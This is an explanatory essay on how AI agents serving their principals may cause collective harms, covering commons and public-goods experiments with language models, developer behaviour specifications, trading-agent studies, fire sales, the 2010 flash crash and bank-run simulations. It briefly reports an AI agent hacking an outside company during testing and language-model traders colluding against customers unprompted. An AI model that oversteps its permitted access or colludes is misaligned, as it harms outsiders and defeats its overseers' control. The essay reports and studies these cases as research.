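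Reid and colleagues report that, for now, companies usually cannot inspect the design, settings or internal state of another organisation's agent. Even with full access, they could not reliably predict what a large language model would do, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads CliqueBot. It may be more practical to put the commitment in simpler software outside the model. Reid and colleagues suggest smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. Two fishing companies could each put down a deposit and lose it under such a contract if their agent exceeded the agreed number of days, provided the contract had a reliable way to count them.

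## Do AI agents care only about their principals?

Premise 1 is that an agent's objective contains only its principal's payoff. A short program such as CliqueBot does exactly what its author wrote, but a large language model learns from human writing, much of it by people who keep promises and worry about their neighbours. Its developer then trains it to refuse some harmful requests. People in Ostrom's experiments restrained themselves even when nothing forced them to, and a model that has learned from people might do the same.

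The argument can hold even if agents care somewhat about people other than their principals. Suppose each of the ten fund agents counts every dollar the other funds lose as a loss of *w* dollars. Selling still leaves the agent's own client $2 million better off than holding, and it costs the other nine funds $9 million in total. The agent therefore sells as long as 9*w* is less than 2, or *w* is less than about 0.22. Below that threshold, an agent that cares a little does as much damage as one that doesn't care at all. So it matters how much weight agents give to other people's losses, and to which kinds of loss.

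### What developers tell their models

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. OpenAI therefore does not want its models to serve only the interests of whoever instructs them, although it calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach.

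The protection a third party gets depends on the rank of the rule that provides it. In an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), root-level rules ranked highest, and nobody could override them. Below them came OpenAI's own system-level rules, then the instructions of developers who build products on the model, then those of users, and finally guidelines, which even a hint from the context could override. The root-level rules were mostly prohibitions on contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm, breaking the law or undermining the ranking itself. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, reports that the October revision kept most of this but put more emphasis on illegality and on exposing private information, and less on physical harm.

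These rules deal well with harm that one agent does to one identifiable victim. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026) describes an example from the new version in which a user tells the model to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means. Customer service says the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model must not invent a death in the family. It must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. In another example, the model writes a birthday invitation for a friend of the user who has recently stopped drinking, and must not mention the friend's sobriety. Neither the airline nor the friend is the model's principal, but the rules give both some protection, to the user's disadvantage.

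The sale in the ten-fund example involves no lie, crime or injury, but it costs each of the other funds 1% of its holding, and their managers may never learn who sold. OpenAI's guidance on side effects comes closest to a rule about this. In March, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explained that models should limit irreversible actions, act in proportion to the objective, avoid bad surprises and prefer steps they can undo, while balancing all this against finishing the task quickly and effectively. A trading agent that followed this guidance might sell slowly or ask first.

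In October, however, OpenAI changed the control of side effects from a root-level principle to a user-level one, which users can explicitly override. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) also reports the change. thezvi regrets it, but passes on an AI model's assessment that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. The change is still awkward for externalities, because the user who can waive the protection is often the one who gains from the side effect. For example, a fund manager can tell an agent to exit the market by noon, and no firm boundary prevents the agent from complying.

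OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that it does not want models to pursue it autonomously. Its reason is that if models chose which instructions to obey according to what OpenAI thinks is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. Its example is a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it would be a violation to insist that the user first justify the business ethically. Smoking does enormous harm, including to people who don't smoke, but one business plan contributes very little to it and the business is legal. This is a defensible position about free choice, and it also means that the model leaves preventing that kind of harm to somebody else.

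The 2025 version also relied on competition. OpenAI gave developers broad latitude because it believed that those who restrict their users too much will lose out in an open market. That may protect users, who can switch to a competitor, but the other nine funds are not the selling agent's customers, so they cannot leave it. The Spec's list of risks has a similar gap. Thezvi gives its new headings as manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. In the ten-fund case, nobody manipulates the agents, the agents do not fail, and each instruction to sell would be nearly harmless if it were the only one.

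The root-level rule against breaking the law could matter a good deal, though. In the fishing model, it took a large fine to keep ten selfish users to 5.5 days each. If the 5.5 days were a legal limit, an agent that refused to break the law would stick to it without any fine, even if its principal would happily have cheated. Such agents would make public rules easier to enforce than the basic model implies. They would help less in enforcing a private agreement among the users, since breaking a promise is not always illegal.

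Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, puts more weight on judgment. thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. Anthropic asks Claude to consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm would be and how many people it would affect, and to extend decency and care to people who are not its principals. One of the aids to moral thinking Anthropic mentions is asking what policy one would want a broader class of agents to follow in the same situation. This is a good question for the ten funds' agents if they all ask it. An agent that asks it alone and holds while the other nine sell just leaves its own client worse off.

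Anthropic's constitution for Claude directly addresses one harm that requires many participants, the illegitimate seizure of power. People who seized power this way have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, and Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse. The same reasoning would apply to a bank run or an overfished sea, but Anthropic has in mind far higher stakes than those of an ordinary sale. In everyday work, it wants Claude to follow a business's reasonable instructions even without a stated reason, much as a new employee would, and a fund's instruction to reduce risk is clearly reasonable.

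Both documents describe how models are meant to behave. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec because training lags behind the text, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, and can't cover every situation, and because a model may behave well in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. Models sometimes break even the firmest rules. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. That harmed an identifiable outsider directly. For small, spread-out harms, where the guidance is much looser, the experiments on groups of agents are better evidence of how agents behave than the documents are.

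### Five agents and a lake

The best-known of these experiments is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues (2024) presented in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents, all running the same language model, fished in a simulated lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent chose how much to catch, and the agents then discussed the results. The remaining fish doubled, up to the 100-ton limit. The fishery collapsed if the stock fell below 5 tons, and a group survived if it was still fishing after 12 months. In two other versions, the agents shared a pasture or polluted the same river.

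Even slight overfishing soon empties the lake. From a full lake, five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 12 tons instead, the stock falls to 80 tons at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, when the agents catch all that remains. Each agent has then caught 32 tons in total, compared with 120 tons over a year at 10 tons a month.

Piatti and colleagues tried 15 models. All but the most powerful failed to keep the resource going, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54% of its runs. Talking was critical to the successes, as in Ostrom's experiments. The researchers attributed most failures to the models not working out how their catches would affect the whole group over time.

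They also tested universalisation, a form of moral reasoning in which one asks "what if everyone did this?" Groups that reasoned this way sustained the resource significantly better. But the prompt included how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink, and even a selfish agent needs to know that if it wants fish next year. Better planning therefore explains the improvement at least as well as concern for others does.

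A replication supports this. Curvo and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiments and found that large models such as GPT-4-turbo could sustain the resource with or without the question, whereas smaller ones failed without it. They also tested newer models, including DeepSeek-V3, and groups of different models, in which the stronger ones could lead the weaker ones to behave more like them. The problem has persisted as models have improved, which suggests that capability is not the only obstacle. In 2026, all three models in the energy reserve experiment ran down a scarce reserve, although those agents could not talk to one another.

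### Games in which it pays to let others contribute

Foresight is enough to save a lake if the agents are patient and fairly few. It doesn't help when a selfish player does best by free-riding, as in a single round of a public-goods game. Suppose four players have $20 each and can put any amount of it into a pot. The organiser adds 60% to the pot and divides it equally. A player gets back only 40 cents of each dollar they put in, so a selfish player puts in nothing. Four selfish players each end up with $20, but they would each have $32 if they had all put in everything.

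In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had language models play a repeated game of this type. As in an earlier experiment with people, the agents could choose between a group whose members could spend money to reward or punish each other and a group without such sanctions. Some models reached a high level of cooperation and sustained it. Others alternated between cooperating and not cooperating, cooperated less over time, or followed a fixed strategy. Surprisingly, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, struggled to cooperate, notably OpenAI's o1 series, while some conventional models did well. In a review of this literature, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation.

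This seems to conflict with the finding that Gemini agents took better care of the energy reserve when they reasoned for longer, but in that case better planning was useful even to a selfish player. In the public-goods game, a player who thinks harder about a single round finds that contributing leaves it worse off. If that is the explanation, more capable agents will look after a shared resource when their principals' long-term interest requires it and otherwise exploit it more efficiently. The evidence for this is thin, since GPT and Grok did not improve with more reasoning. Repetition and sanctions can also make contributing worthwhile for a selfish player.

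Selfishness cannot explain every failure to cooperate either. Yadav and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise the revenue of the whole group and let them help each other without losing anything themselves. Capable models still failed to cooperate, and OpenAI's o3 did worse than the smaller o3-mini. An agent that withholds such help after its principal has asked for it isn't acting in anyone's interest. In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, this is a problem of control, which clearer procedures may fix. A bad result in one of these games is therefore weak evidence that the agents cared only about themselves.

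Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found that recent models generally defected in one-off dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning. They then added arrangements that game theorists recommend to make cooperation worthwhile: repeated play, reputations, a mediator who could make decisions for the players, and contracts under which players pay each other based on their actions. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repetition was much less effective when agents kept meeting new partners, who could not punish them for what they had done to others.

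This pattern is close to what the five-step argument predicts. The agents mostly ignored the other players' losses when those losses had no consequences for the agents themselves, and changed their behavior when they did. A model that itself cared strongly about the other players would have needed fewer contracts.

Cooperation among agents can also harm outsiders. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite market experiments in which language models settled on collusive outcomes, or divided a market between them, without being told to. Customers pay for this collusion, so a high score for cooperation within a group is weak evidence of how its members treat outsiders.

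### Traders that follow instructions at a loss

In most of these games the researchers decided what the agents should want, which leaves open what a model does when its instructions conflict with its profits. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market where language models trade shares that pay uncertain dividends. The agents submit orders to buy or sell in each round, and each agent gets its role from a short description in plain English. Value investors compare the price with what the share is worth, momentum traders follow the trend, and market makers offer both to buy and to sell.

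One agent played "a speculator who tries to profit from market inefficiencies". It expected a dividend of $1.40 and divided this by the 5% interest rate to value each share at $28. The price was $29, so it offered to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50, as one would expect from a competent trader who wants to make money.

But the agents kept to their roles even when doing so lost them money. They took prices and dividends into account, yet kept their strategies as the market changed. Lopez-Lira concludes that language models try to follow their instructions accurately and do not inherently maximise profit.

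Premise 1 therefore needs a small correction for such agents. They pursue their instructions, which may cover more or less than the principal's payoff. A momentum trader that buys all the way up a bubble harms its client as well as the market. A market maker that keeps buying while everyone else sells may lose money and soften the fall for the others. Neither weighs other people's losses. If the ten funds had told their agents to hold whatever happened, the agents would presumably have held, although no fund had a selfish reason to give that instruction.

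Agents' willingness to follow instructions that lose their principals money may also be temporary. Under the October 2026 Model Spec, models should follow the spirit as well as the letter of an instruction, and thezvi notes that a model should check with users when it expects that they would not endorse their own request on reflection. A trading agent trained this way would warn a client that the strategy was losing money, and most clients would then change it. As agents get better at understanding what their principals really want, they will serve them better and come closer to premise 1, which will reduce accidental restraint as well as accidental losses.

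### From games to deployed agents

None of these experiments put an agent to work for a real client at the expense of real strangers. The groups were small, often four or five agents, and were frequently made up of copies of one model. In GovSim, the agents could see the lake's fish stock shrink and could talk to everyone who fished there. A fund's trading agent, by contrast, sees prices and its own orders but may not know who else holds the asset, how much they have borrowed or what they will do next. Even if it wanted to avoid harming them, it would often not know how.

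Trivedi and colleagues think that the way AI systems are usually built makes this worse. Developers train and test models on material that does not react, such as fixed sets of text and test questions. Once in use, the models interact with people, firms and other AI systems that adapt to them. A system can match its specification perfectly, "values included", and still make matters worse for everyone. As evidence, they point to recommendation algorithms that polarise audiences, pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high, and the stock market's Flash Crash, in which automated trading contributed to the instability. These examples show that a system can do its job and still cause collective harm. They are weaker evidence about values, because most such algorithms had a narrow target, like engagement or profit, and no values in their specification.

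Another difficulty is that agents' behaviour can depend on wording. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite experiments in which language models behaved differently when a game was framed differently, even though its strategic structure stayed the same. A business that deploys an agent writes its own instructions, and a phrase about beating the competition could remove the restraint that a researcher measured with neutral wording, while a phrase about the community could increase it.

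Models also change faster than researchers can publish. GovSim's results come from 2024 models, and the o1 series is from the same year, so their exact scores are mainly of historical interest. The findings most likely to last are about conditions that also mattered for human fishers and farmers: whether an agent can talk to the others, whether it will meet them again, whether a contract binds them and whether its own principal shares the loss.

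Premise 1 poorly describes what developers want from their agents, and often how those agents behave, when the harm is a lie, a crime or an injury to an identifiable person. But it is still the best working assumption for lawful transactions that slightly harm a great many people. The documents leave most such harms to the user's discretion, and the agents in the experiments seldom held back out of concern for others alone.

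Researchers could easily test this more directly by giving an agent a client and a deal that earns the client $50 but costs outsiders $900 in total, and varying only how the cost is spread. In one version a single named person loses $900, in another nine people lose $100 each, and in a third 900 people lose $1 each. Stating the losses in the instructions would rule out poor foresight as an explanation, and using one agent would rule out failures of coordination. If the agent gave up the $50 to protect the named person but accepted the deal when the loss was spread over 900 people, it would be following rules about visible harm. If it turned down every version, it would be counting the cost to others, and the researchers could then raise the client's profit until it accepted, to measure how much weight it gives a stranger's dollar.

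## How one trader's selling harms others: forced selling and runs

When the ten funds in the opening example all sold, the buyers gained the $100 million that the funds lost. A pecuniary externality like this one does harm overall only if the lower price destroys something as well as transferring money.

### When a lower price is a real loss

Suppose a shipping company can owe its lender at most 80% of the market value of its ships. A rival sells several ships in a hurry, which lowers the price of all ships, so the company has to sell one to reduce its debt. That ship earned the company $10 million a year, but it earns the less experienced buyer only $7 million. Even if the buyer got a bargain, nobody receives the missing $3 million a year. Without the debt limit, the rival's sale would only have changed what the company's ships were worth on paper.

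Greenwald and Stiglitz's 1986 theorem allows for losses like this, and later economists worked out where they arise. In 2008 Guido Lorenzoni showed that firms can borrow too much in good times because each ignores how its own sales in a crisis will lower the price for the others. Dávila and Korinek (2016), in *Pecuniary Externalities in Economies with Financial Frictions*, distinguished two ways a price change can be inefficient. They compared the market with a planner who faces the same borrowing limits as everybody else, so the planner cannot improve on the market just by removing them.

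The shipping company suffers from what Dávila and Korinek call a collateral externality, in which a lower price tightens other people's borrowing limits. In the version in Uribe and Schmitt-Grohé's *Financial Frictions and Aggregate Instability*, a borrower who owns an amount *k* of an asset with price *q* can owe at most κ*qk*, where κ is a fraction below 1. Each borrower takes *q* as given, although together they determine it. Dávila and Korinek found that collateral externalities generally lead to too much borrowing.

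The other kind, a distributive externality, arises when a dollar is worth more to one side of the market than to the other. A firm on the edge of bankruptcy might have paid $1.30 in advance for an extra dollar in the crisis, while the buyer of its assets would have promised that dollar for $1.10. With complete insurance markets, the two would have traded such promises until they valued the dollar equally, and a fall in the asset price would then be a harmless transfer. Without that insurance, a planner can help both by raising the asset price in the crisis and compensating the buyer beforehand. But if the firms short of money are buying assets in the crisis, a lower price helps them, so this externality can lead to too little borrowing as well as too much.

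A large fall in price is therefore not proof of inefficiency. In one economy that Dávila and Korinek describe, insurance is complete and debt limits do not depend on prices, so forced sales of any size are efficient. They also show that prices can cause inefficiency even when nobody is forced to sell.

### Ten funds with debts

Each of the ten funds still holds $100 million of the asset, but now $90 million of that is financed with debt and only $10 million with the fund's own money, its equity. Lenders let a fund hold assets worth at most ten times its equity, so all ten are at the limit. As in the opening example, every $10 million of sales lowers the price by 0.1%.

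Bad news then lowers the price by 1%. Each fund's holding is now worth $99 million and its equity is $9 million. With that equity, the fund may hold only $90 million, so it must sell $9 million.

One fund's sale lowers the price by 0.09%. This costs the fund about $0.08 million on the $90 million it still holds, and costs the other nine funds a combined $0.73 million or so. As in the fishing model with ten users, each seller bears a tenth of the harm. The ten sales together lower the price by 0.9%, which puts every fund over its limit again.

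| | Each fund sells | Price falls by | Each fund's equity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news | – | 1.00% | $9.00 million |
| First round | $9.0 million | 0.90% | $8.19 million |
| Second round | $7.3 million | 0.73% | $7.59 million |
| Third round | $5.4 million | 0.54% | $7.18 million |
| All later rounds | $9.7 million | 0.97% | $6.51 million |

The rounds of selling get smaller because the funds have less left to sell. By the end, the price is about 4.1% below where it started, and each fund has lost more than a third of its equity, whereas the news alone would have caused a loss of a tenth.

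An agent can choose how much its fund borrows, but once the fund has to sell, the agent has no choice. Suppose one fund had borrowed only $80 million, for a holding of $90 million, while the others borrowed to the limit. It would have finished with about $0.30 million more equity, and the other nine together would have had about $1.9 million more. A loyal agent would compare its own fund's $0.30 million with the income from a larger holding and ignore the other funds' $1.9 million. If all ten funds had borrowed only $80 million each, the bad news would not have forced any of them to sell.

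If the price later recovers to 1% below its starting level, each fund regains about $2.1 million on its remaining holdings. The other $0.4 million that each fund lost through the selling went to the buyers, who bought at low prices. On those assumptions, the spiral causes no overall loss to society. It does cause one if a fund has to close before the recovery, if the funds stop lending to businesses that depend on them, or if the new owners manage the asset badly.

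The rounds in the table are what Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen called a loss spiral in their 2009 analysis. They also described a margin spiral, in which lenders respond to falling and volatile prices by demanding more equity for each dollar of holdings. If the lenders had cut the limit from ten times equity to eight in response to the bad news, each fund would have had to sell $27 million in the first round instead of $9 million. A lender that does this protects its own money and also ignores the effect on everyone else's collateral.

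### The quantitative funds of August 2007

Something similar seems to have happened to a group of hedge funds in the second week of August 2007. These funds used computer models to buy shares that looked cheap and bet against an equal value of shares that looked expensive, so that market-wide movements would roughly cancel out. The press reported that some of the most consistently profitable funds had lost 5% to 30% so far that month.

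The funds keep their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought the shares that had done worst the day before and bet against those that had done best. Its average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007 as more money pursued such opportunities. They estimated that, per dollar of capital, a fund in 2007 needed about $9 of positions to earn what $2 of positions had earned in 1998.

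The strategy lost 1.16% on Tuesday 7 August, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, though its daily returns normally varied by about half a percent. With $8 of positions per dollar of capital, a fund would have lost a little over a quarter of its money in those three days. On Friday the fund would have gained 23.67%. A fund that kept all its positions would have ended the week down between 1.7% and 5.5%, depending on how it adjusted their size each day.

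The US stock market as a whole rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday, so bad news about companies does not explain the losses. Khandani and Lo think one or more large funds sold in a hurry, perhaps because losses on mortgage investments had led to a margin call, a lender's demand for more collateral. Their selling moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Those funds then reduced their positions, either to limit their risk or because their lenders required it, which Khandani and Lo call "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". The quick recovery supports this explanation, since prices would have stayed down if the shares had lost value.

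In a follow-up of the same name, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2008), Khandani and Lo examined records of about 805 million trades. They concluded that the selling had begun in July, and that it did so much damage in August partly because market makers withdrew. Market makers normally buy from anyone in a hurry to sell, then resell later. Each had good reason to step back from a falling market, but their withdrawal left the remaining sellers without buyers. Khandani and Lo stress that all their evidence is indirect.

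The funds had automated their choice of shares, which helps explain why they held so many of the same ones. But there is little sign that the software malfunctioned, and the decisions to cut positions came from managers, lenders and risk limits. Khandani and Lo imagine funds that buy shares with odd identification numbers and bet against those with even numbers. The rule is meaningless, but if enough funds followed it and one large fund closed its positions, the others would lose money too. Similar spirals had occurred with much less automated trading, as in the bond trades of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998.

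The funds' models left out a risk to their own clients, because they estimated risk from past price movements that included no sudden sale by similar funds. Better estimates might have persuaded some managers to borrow less, but not as little as would have been best for the group. Khandani and Lo point out that an agreement to reduce borrowing would be a prisoner's dilemma, because each manager could earn more by borrowing while the others held back.

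### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share indices were already more than 4% below the previous day's close, amid worries about European debt, when they fell another 5–6% within minutes in the flash crash. They rebounded almost as quickly. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points before closing 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the two main US market regulators, traced the plunge to a large sale of E-Minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale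 should take, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes.

*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains how this rule created a feedback loop. The first sales raised trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster, which raised volume again. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell within seconds, absorbed some of the early selling, but they keep only small holdings and soon began trading contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the official report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At a rate of 9%, that volume alone would have required the algorithm to sell roughly 2,400 more contracts, though the high-frequency traders had taken only about 200 off the market. Arbitrageurs, who profit from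 price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The rebound began when the futures exchange's automatic pause took effect.

People agree on the size of the sale but disagree about how much of the crash it explains. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the seller, Waddell & Reed, said that its trades were about 1% of the day's E-Mini volume and that the market would normally absorb such a sale easily. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote that there was no single culprit and that buyers were already scarce before the sale. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the following year.

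In a paper published in 2017, Andrei Kirilenko and three co-authors studied the records of individual trading accounts and found that the high-frequency traders had kept to their usual trading pattern as prices fell. This agrees with another CFTC commissioner, Scott O'Malia, whom Opalesque quotes as saying that "the algorithms operated as programmed". The crash is therefore good evidence that programs can produce a result none of their owners intended, and do so too quickly for people to step in.

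The episode is weaker evidence for the argument about externalities. The mutual fund company had its own reasons to set a minimum price, because it did not have to sell that afternoon and a rule that ignores the price hurts the seller too by continuing to sell as the price gets worse. Because share prices recovered so fast, most of what sellers lost at the bottom went to whoever bought from them. The programs also followed fairly simple rules, so we can learn little from the episode about how an agent that can reason about other traders would behave.

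### Why investors run

Debt limits forced the funds in the forced-selling example to sell, whereas in a run people choose to leave because they fear that others will leave first. Mutual funds are exposed to runs because they promise to buy back investors' shares at short notice, while some of their assets are hard to sell quickly. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested how AI agents behave in this situation.

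In their game, 50 investors own one share each in a fund. Thirty of them must decide whether to redeem their share now for 1 or stay until the fund's investments mature. The other 20 always stay. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to raise 1 in cash, because a hurried sale fetches a poor price. If *W* investors redeem, each one who stays receives

((50 − 1.25*W*)/(50 − *W*)) × 2θ,

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the investments do.

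At a θ of 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems. It pays exactly 1 if 20 others redeem, and about 0.79 if all 29 other active investors do. An investor who expects the others to stay should stay as well, and an investor who expects them all to leave should leave. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, as in the coordination game with the fishing net. If all 30 leave, the 50 investors receive 45 between them, compared with 60 if everyone stays. (Whoever buys the fund's assets cheaply may gain some of the difference, but the model does not follow the buyers.)

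Anand and colleagues derived four predictions from this model:

1. If everyone knows θ, all active investors redeem when it is below 0.5 and all stay when it is above about 0.76. In between, either can happen.
2. It makes no difference if θ is instead the probability that the fund pays out in full, with nothing for those who stay if it defaults. The average payoff is the same, and the model's investors care only about the average.
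3. If each investor sees only a private and slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, there is a single threshold, about 0.57 with these numbers. Investors redeem if their estimate is below it and stay otherwise.
4. The more the fund loses by selling assets in a hurry, the more investors redeem from a sound fund.

### Agents that learned to leave too early

The researchers first filled the 30 places with Q-learning agents, which start with no knowledge of the game and learn by trial and error. For each level of θ, an agent estimates what it earns by redeeming and what it earns by staying. After each round, it replaces the estimate for the action it took with 90% of the old estimate plus 10% of what it just earned. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate. At first it often chooses at random instead, but it does so less and less over 500,000 rounds.

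Without default risk, these agents all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. This is the best policy for an investor who expects each of the others to be equally likely to redeem or stay.

Default risk made the agents redeem far too often, up to a θ of roughly 0.85, although it should have changed nothing. At θ = 0.8, an investor who stays earns 1.05 on average even if all 29 others leave, and 1.6 if they stay, yet the agents still ended up redeeming for 1.

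Anand and colleagues explain this by the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids even cold ones. Suppose an agent has correctly learned that staying is worth 1.6 at a θ of 0.8. Each default pays it nothing and lowers that estimate by a tenth. Five defaults in a row would lower it to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance of this in any five rounds is about 1 in 3,000, but it is likely to happen over many thousands of rounds. The agent then redeems, and by that point it experiments so rarely that it may never find out that staying pays more. Since a default hits everyone who stayed, many agents lower their estimates in the same round.

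Further tests support this explanation. When the researchers made defaults less severe but kept the average payoff unchanged, the agents redeemed much less. If investors still received 0.75 in a default, the agents stayed at every θ where staying was clearly better. A lower learning rate, which gave each new loss less weight, only postponed the problem. The runs were worse when all investors could redeem and the fund could run out of cash, with agents redeeming up to a θ of about 0.95.

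### Language models that could not agree

The researchers then used 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each copy read a description of the game and chose once, with instructions to maximise its own return. Default risk barely changed their choices, because they calculated average payoffs and did not learn from losses.

They also did the arithmetic well, working out that at a θ of 0.6, staying would stop paying once 20 others redeemed. But they disagreed about how many would. Some copies stayed because they expected the others to settle on the outcome that was best for all. Others redeemed because they expected a rush for safety, treated each choice by the others as equally likely, or prepared for the worst. The result was a partial run, although every copy had the same instructions and the researchers had set the model to vary its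 answers as little as possible.

Giving each copy its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ brought their choices close to the theory, because all of them assumed that the others would redeem below some threshold. With less accurate estimates, the Q-learning agents redeemed more than the theory predicts. The language models also redeemed more when hurried sales became more costly, by about as much as predicted.

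Fewer copies chose the equivalent of redeeming when the researchers removed all mention of funds and shares from the instructions and called the choices A and B. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback has made language models cautious about money, but they did not test this.

R1 dates from 2025, and other models might form different expectations. The game also leaves out most of what investors see in a real crisis, such as news, prices and the withdrawals of others. The researchers chose Q-learning, a simple method, partly because its behaviour is easy to explain. Trading firms may use methods that explore more or handle rare losses better. Still, the comparison is informative because both kinds of agent faced the same payoffs and failed in different ways. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (ECB, 2026), the researchers' own summary, concludes that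 an AI's design can matter as much for stability as the state of the economy.

### Ignoring others or learning badly

Anand and colleagues write that each of their agents is aligned with its own objective, yet that groups of them can reach inefficient outcomes. This fairly describes the language models, but not the Q-learning agents that redeem at a θ of 0.8. Those agents fail at their own objective, since each would earn more on average by staying, whatever the others did. Their principals have a selfish reason to retrain or replace them. The cause of this mistake does not depend on other investors being present, so a lone Q-learning agent facing default risk should make it too. The researchers tested a lone agent only without default risk, and it chose almost perfectly.

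In a run at a θ of 0.6, by contrast, an agent that stays while the other 29 leave costs its client about 0.21, so a loyal agent leaves. Its exit takes about 0.71 from the 20 investors who cannot leave, because the fund has to sell still more assets at a poor price. An agent that counted those losses in full would stay even during the run.

The partial runs of the language models lie between these cases. At a θ of 0.6, redeeming was the right choice for a copy only if more than 20 others redeemed too, and no copy could have known whether they would. Shared expectations might solve this problem even if the agents had no concern for others, but the agents could just as well all expect a run. Better training would stop the Q-learning agents from redeeming from a sound fund at a θ of 0.8, but at 0.6 even perfectly trained agents will run if they expect the others to.

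## When many trading agents behave alike

The 30 copies of R1 in the European Central Bank's experiment disagreed about whether to redeem their shares. Markets need some disagreement because a fund that wants to sell has to find a buyer, which is hard if every fund relies on the same model and they all want to sell at once. Researchers call reliance on the same or very similar models a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

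Variety among traders is a shared resource that nobody owns, like a common pasture. When a firm replaces its own unusual model with the one everybody else uses, it slightly reduces the variety that all traders benefit from.

### More accurate models, less accurate prices

Suppose ten funds each estimate what an asset is worth, and the market price settles at the average of their estimates. Each fund has its own model, which is typically wrong by $10, too high as often as too low, and the ten models' mistakes are unrelated. Many of the mistakes cancel out, so the price is typically wrong by only about $3. A software company then offers a model that is typically wrong by $7. If all ten funds buy it, each fund's estimate improves, but they all make the same mistake, so averaging no longer helps and the price is typically wrong by $7 too.

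The first fund to switch makes the price slightly more accurate. Every later switch makes it less accurate, and the last one raises the typical error from about $6.40 to $7. In general, if *N* models each have an error variance (average squared error) of σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*N*.

The part with *N* shrinks as more models join in, but ρσ² stays the same however many there are.

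The effect of a wrong price is partly a transfer of money between buyers and sellers (a pecuniary externality), but it causes real losses when companies use the price to decide what to build, or when a fall forces indebted funds to sell.

Unlike pastures, markets also reward people for being different. If nine funds use the popular model and it overvalues the asset, a tenth fund with an independent estimate can profit by selling to them. Another fund using the popular model could not, because the price already reflects that model's estimate. Self-interest will therefore preserve some variety, though perhaps not enough.

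### Two firms and one algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a more accurate algorithm may not improve decisions overall when firms share it. In their hiring example, two firms choose from the same candidates and hire one each. The firms act in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list.

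Suppose there are three candidates, and one is so much better than the others that the firms care only about hiring that one. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm's ranking does so 60% of the time. These figures come from the Mallows model, a standard formula in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, here by a factor of 2 for a firm's own ranking and 2.2 for the algorithm's. Each firm's chance of hiring the best candidate is as follows.

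| | Firm 2 uses its own ranking | Firm 2 uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 uses its own ranking | 44.2% each | Firm 1: 43.1%; firm 2: 46.3% |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm | Firm 1: 46.3%; firm 2: 43.1% | 43.8% each |

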